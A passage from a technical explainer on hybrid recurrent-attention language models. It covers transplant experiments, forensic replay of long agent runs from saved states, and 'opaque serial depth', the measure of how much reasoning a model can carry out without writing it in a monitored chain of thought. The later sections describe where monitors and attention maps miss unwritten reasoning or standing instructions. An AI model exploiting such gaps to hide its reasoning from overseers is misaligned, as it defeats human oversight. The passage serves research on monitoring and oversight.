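| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The controls are important because a flexible enough map could solve an eight-entry lookup by itself. The map alone did not solve it, and the donor's block worked only with its recurrence switched on. The result in the last row is weaker. Granite 7B splits the task across two blocks with an attention layer between them, and its blocks restored little of the 75% that this shortened version of Qwen normally achieves.

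A similar spread appears within the Qwen family as models grow. The table gives averages over three prompt layouts. "Redirected" means the model answered the other prompt's question after the researchers transplanted the output of all its Address blocks.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
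| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides the first reader, which influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and transplanting any single block doesn't change the answer. Transplanting all five Address blocks of the 27-billion-parameter model together can redirect almost every answer, but the model answers every question correctly without them, so removing them would not reveal this influence. The 35-billion-parameter model, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, depends on its blocks much more, so size isn't the only factor.

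Kimi K3 is far larger than any model in these experiments, so a search for its Address blocks might have to test many combinations. Its attention layers also do much more than look up one of eight one-word values. In the language task, the question came immediately after the instruction. A state that still carries an instruction one sentence later may lose it after a hundred thousand tokens of tool output, and none of these studies varied that distance.

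### What an attention map leaves out

The experiments suggest that an attention map of a hybrid can show which entry the model used. In the normal run of Qwen3.5-9B, the reader gave 83% of its attention to the right entry, and when a transplant changed the answer, the reader's attention moved too.

The attention map doesn't show why the model attended to that entry. After the transplant, the question in the text is about ginger but the reader attends to banana. The recurrent states of layers 16–18 cause this difference, and the reader's attention weights don't explain it. Transformers have a milder version of this problem, since a query also depends on earlier layers, but a researcher can trace the query back through those layers' attention maps. In a hybrid, part of that path runs through recurrences, so the researcher has to unroll them or intervene on the states.

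Standing instructions are harder to trace. In the state-swap, the cache held an instruction to answer in French, but the model answered in German. An analyst who looked only at the cache would have found the wrong instruction. In an ordinary run, the cache and the state come from the same text, so the analyst can at least find the instruction by reading the prompt. But a long prompt may contain several conflicting instructions, and the attention weights may not show which one shaped the reply.

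Attention knockout could mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher blocks all attention to the words "Answer only in French" and the model continues in French. In a transformer, this would suggest that the model had already copied the instruction to other tokens, and the researcher could block those next. In Qwen3.5-4B, the states alone preserved the requested language in 70% of cases, so the model might well continue in French even if the researcher blocked every attention path from the instruction. To find out whether the instruction mattered, the researcher would also have to replace the states with ones from a text without the instruction.

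## Inspecting a long run: saved states, replay and written reasoning

The experiments on hybrid models used short prompts, so researchers could save every state they needed. But an agent's run can last a million tokens, and anyone investigating it afterwards, perhaps because the agent deleted the wrong files, has only what the server saved.

Suppose the agent ran on Kimi K3 and the server kept its final memory. The investigator can truncate the attention layers' cache after any token to get exactly what those layers had stored at that point. But only the final version of the recurrent states remains. Kimi K3.1 Pro combines Kimi Delta Attention with sparse attention, according to vLLM, so a server running it could also log which cache entries the model selected at each step. That log would not record the earlier recurrent states.

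### Why the updates can't be undone

An investigator can't recover an earlier state by working backwards from the last one, even if they know every token in between. In the three-key example, the delta rule stored 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) and turned the state (5, 7) into (5.84, 8.12). The same write also turns (5.6, 7.8) into (5.84, 8.12), so a write at full strength can't be reversed.

With a weaker write, the step is reversible in principle, but rounding errors grow quickly. Undoing a decay of 0.5 doubles any error in the state, and undoing ten such decays multiplies it by 1,024.

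### Where servers save states

Prefix caching runs into the same problem, so serving software saves copies of the state along the way. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes three rules for choosing the positions:

- Save a state at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens.
- Save one at the end of each prompt, because the next turn of a conversation usually begins by repeating that prompt.
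- Save one elsewhere only after a second request has shared the text up to that point.

The software has to copy each state before the next token overwrites it. According to LMSYS, SGLang keeps only a few states for each line of text, discards the least recently used ones, and may discard a state while keeping the cache entries for the same tokens.

These rules favour text that future requests are likely to reuse, which may not include the part an investigator cares about. States saved at the end of a prompt are the most promising for inspecting an agent's run. The agent software usually sends the model a new prompt each time a tool returns a result, so a state saved at the end of that prompt captures the point after the model has processed the tool's output but before it responds.

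An investigator who wanted to save states at regular intervals would need much more storage. The table is for the longest text K3 accepts, 1,048,576 tokens, and uses K3's state size from the earlier memory calculation, at both two and four bytes per number in the recurrent matrices.

| Tokens between snapshots | Snapshots | Storage, 2 bytes | Storage, 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 32 | 7.4 GB | 14.4 GB |
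| 8,192 | 128 | 29.7 GB | 57.5 GB |
| 1,000 | 1,048 | 243 GB | 471 GB |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 244 TB | 471 TB |

The attention layers' cache for the same text takes 29 GB and is a complete record of every token in those layers. Saving a snapshot every 1,000 tokens takes 8 to 16 times as much storage and cancels the memory advantage of the hybrid design. If snapshots are less than 2,923 tokens apart (5,650 at four bytes per number), a version of K3 with attention in all 93 layers would need less storage and would have an entry for every token in every layer.

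Storing these amounts is practical for a single run that someone has already decided to investigate, since 243 GB fits on an ordinary disk. It is much harder to justify for every run on a busy server.

### Replaying from a snapshot

The transcript is by far the smallest record. A million token IDs at three bytes each take about 3 MB, and with the weights and any images the model received, they are enough to recompute every state. Snapshots shorten the recomputation. vLLM generated 118 tokens per second for a single user of K3 on 16 GPUs, without speculative decoding. At that speed, stepping through the longest possible run token by token takes about two and a half hours, while covering the 32,768 tokens between two snapshots takes less than five minutes. Prefill can reach a chosen position faster, but it doesn't normally save the state after every token.

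vLLM (2026) points out that replaying from an earlier state would lose much of the benefit of prefix caching. Speed matters less to an investigator, who can also change the text before replaying it. To test whether a web page misled the agent, for example, they could restore the state from just before the page, cut the attention cache at the same token, put in a harmless page and let the model continue. Because the model normally picks its tokens partly at random, they would need to repeat both versions several times.

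A replay must also use the same arithmetic as the original run. While adding speculative decoding to SGLang, LMSYS found that it is easy to get this wrong. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) describes the earlier method, which kept a separate copy of the state for each drafted token so that the software could return to the state after the last accepted token. For K3, SGLang now stores only each drafted token's key, value and gates, and applies the accepted updates afterwards. This takes about 1 KB per token in each head, instead of 64 KB.

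The first version recalculated the gates with a slightly different formula. Every output looked correct, but the state drifted from the true one. The developers fixed this by storing the original gate values and repeating the operations in the same order, which gives a bit-for-bit identical state. An investigator should compare a replayed state with a saved one where possible, because matching text doesn't prove that the states match.

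### Rebuilding a state from recent text

SuffixReplay, the method Liu and colleagues used to rebuild states approximately, needs no snapshots. It stores the vectors that enter each run of consecutive recurrent layers, but only for the last four of every 64 tokens. To rebuild a state, it starts from a state of zeros and passes the most recent stored vectors through the recurrent layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the stored vectors take 2.2 KiB per token. One snapshot takes 49 MiB, about as much as the cache entries of 1,500 tokens, so saving one every 8,192 tokens takes 6.1 KiB per token.

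The 128 vectors that were enough for the Qwen models come from the last 2,048 tokens, and only one in every 16 of those tokens is used directly. The loss varies by model and task. On RULER's variable-tracking test with 128,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid kept 41% of its normal score with 16 vectors and 82% with 512, while Qwen3.6-27B kept its full score with 16.

SuffixReplay's good scores make it useful for serving, but they don't establish that the rebuilt state is a reliable record of the original, because the intact attention cache could make up for gaps in it. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a rebuilt state keeps a standing instruction from the start of a long prompt, such as one to reply in German. Part of the instruction could survive, because the stored vectors come from the original run and may already reflect it. An investigator studying why the model followed an early instruction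 should use an exact replay.

### Compressing states

Compression could reduce the storage that snapshots need. In *SINKSTATE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write each state matrix as a sum of simple components, each the product of one column and one row, ordered by size. They drop components smaller than 0.3% or 1% of the largest, depending on the model. In the models they examined, 2 to 16 of up to 128 components were enough to reproduce 99% of the layer's output.

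Recomputing this sum after every token would be far too slow, so the system, SinkState, collects eight tokens at a time and merges them into the eight largest components. The CPU, which is mostly idle while the GPU generates text, removes duplicates among the smaller components.

SinkState reduced the peak memory for recurrent states by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in four hybrid models with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. Accuracy on six benchmarks changed by −1.6 to +2.6 points, with no consistent direction. Jiang and colleagues found a similar concentration in Kimi Linear but did not run SinkState on that model or on K3. Even if K3's states shrank by a factor of 2.6, snapshots every 1,000 tokens would take 94 GB at two bytes per number, more than three times the size of the attention cache.

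Compressed states may also lose details that an investigator needs. The largest single direction accounted for 39–74% of the total squared size of the queries, keys or values on text from books, and 72–90% on random tokens. The largest components therefore depend little on what the text means, and the details that distinguish one text from another may lie in smaller components. Compression barely changed the models' recall scores, but hybrids retrieve exact details mainly through attention, so those scores are weak evidence that the compressed states kept everything of interest.

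### Information that never appears in the text

The transcript is also useful because reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer or act, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something harmful. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) suggests that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures, because recurrence could let a model do long reasoning without writing it down.

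Unwritten information can be stored in a model's cache as well as in recurrent states. DeepSeek V3's filler dots, for example, passed on useful information through their cache entries. A written token in K3 carries at most about 17 bits, while the attention layers alone store 221,184 bits for it.

A better comparison between the designs is how many steps, each depending on the one before, a model can take without writing anything. In a transformer, information can move up to the next layer or across to a later token, but never down to a lower layer. The model can pass a result from the top layer back through the lower layers only by writing a token. A long calculation made of dependent steps must therefore appear at least partly in the text.

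### Counting unwritten steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "opaque serial depth" for the length of the longest unwritten chain. They break the computation into operations on at most two numbers each, and any number of operations can run in parallel. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. For Gemma 3 27B, a transformer from Google, they calculate a depth of at most 11,662 steps at its maximum text length, of which only 340 depend on the length of the text.

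For a general recurrent network, their bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so a million tokens could produce a chain of a million updates. But this bound is far too pessimistic for Mamba-2 or the delta rule. If Wₜ stands for what token t writes, each update is Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + Wₜ, and two of them combine into one:

S₂ = A₂(A₁S₀ + W₁) + W₂ = (A₂A₁)S₀ + (A₂W₁ + W₂)

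Two neighbouring updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can combine all the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For K3's maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, this takes 20 rounds. Servers still update the state one token at a time while generating text, but the pairwise calculation gives the same result apart from rounding.

This works because A and W depend on the vectors that enter the layer and not on the state, so an intermediate result in the layer's state can't affect which update the layer applies next. In an older recurrent network it can, because the network applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step. That function also prevents the updates from combining in this way.

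Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate depth for a standard transformer:

L × (4 log₂D + log₂T + 17)

L is the number of layers, D the length of the residual-stream vector and T the number of tokens. With D = 4,096 and T = 1,048,576, each layer contributes 48 + 20 + 17 = 85 steps. In a delta-rule layer with 128-dimensional keys, each of the 20 rounds multiplies two 128-by-128 matrices, which takes about eight steps, so the rounds add about 160 steps instead of 20. This makes the layer roughly two to three times as deep as an attention layer. If its updates had to run one after another, it would be roughly 100,000 times as deep as an attention layer. Mamba-2 adds less than the delta rule because its A is a single number.

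Sheffield and colleagues similarly conclude that K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they call "somewhat concerning" but probably less so than the same depth from extra layers. Their measure can also overstate depth. It counts about 12,200 steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has no recurrent layers, because of a repeated normalization that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. They consider this a flaw in the measure, since such a calculation can't do any dangerous reasoning.

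### Delta rules that can swap

Some versions of the delta rule can track changes that the ordinary version can't, even though their updates can still be combined in pairs. Suppose a state holds (5, 7), and the next token has the key (0.71, −0.71) and writes no new value. The ordinary rule at full strength changes the state to (6, 6), which loses the difference between the two numbers. Olmo Hybrid's doubled erasing strength swaps them, giving (7, 5). Decay alone can't do this because it can only shrink the numbers.

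A layer that can swap entries can keep track of a long series of exchanges. This helps explain why the doubled strength improved Olmo Hybrid's ability to track changing variables. A model with such layers could follow a changing situation through a long text without writing down the current state, so a monitor would see no record of it. But any series of swaps is equivalent to a single rearrangement, so 20 rounds are still enough for a million tokens. The layer can carry out a long list of changes that its inputs specify, but the outcome of one change can't determine the next.

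### Models that loop before writing

Other designs add far more depth by feeding a model's results back to lower layers without writing a token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. Continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's experimental COCONUT, feeds the final internal vector back into the first layer in place of a written token. The table compares the designs using estimates from Brown-Cohen, Sheffield and their colleagues.

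| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | proportional to the number of layers, and grows very slowly with text length |
| Mamba-2 or delta-rule layers | moderately longer than in a standard transformer |
| General recurrent network | grows in proportion to text length |
| Looped transformer | one pass through the layers times the number of loops |
| Continuous latent reasoning | one pass times the number of unwritten reasoning steps |

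Latent reasoning that takes 1,000 steps without writing text is 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. In one proposed variant of the looped transformer, different loops share entries in the KV cache, so an early loop at one token can read what a late loop stored at the previous token. The longest chain of computation then grows with the text, even though the model has no fixed-size state. The length of this chain therefore depends less on whether a model keeps a cache or a state than on whether its results can return to lower layers without being written as text.

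A low depth doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought is complete or honest. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to be calculated before training, and it counts written reasoning as readable even if training later garbles the text. A harmful act that takes only a few steps of thought may also leave no trace in the text. A standing instruction carried in the state may leave no trace either, because the model can follow it without a long chain of reasoning.

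### Evidence from trained models

Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. They say the cause is unclear, but a deeper architecture could have contributed. Some press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. None of this specifically implicates recurrent states. Redwood Research, where most of Sheffield's co-authors work, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much unwritten reasoning their architectures could allow.

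Depth calculations describe what a design permits, so they can't show whether a trained hybrid leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than a transformer does. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which are both openly published, would suit a direct test. A researcher could give both models problems that require two, three or more dependent steps, forbid them to write anything before the answer, and compare how accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. The researcher could then allow written reasoning, remove or change one step, and measure how often each model still reaches its original answer. A model that often does so probably didn't depend on the written step.

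Differences in how well the fine-tuning suited each model, or Olmo Hybrid's doubled erasing strength, could also affect the result.
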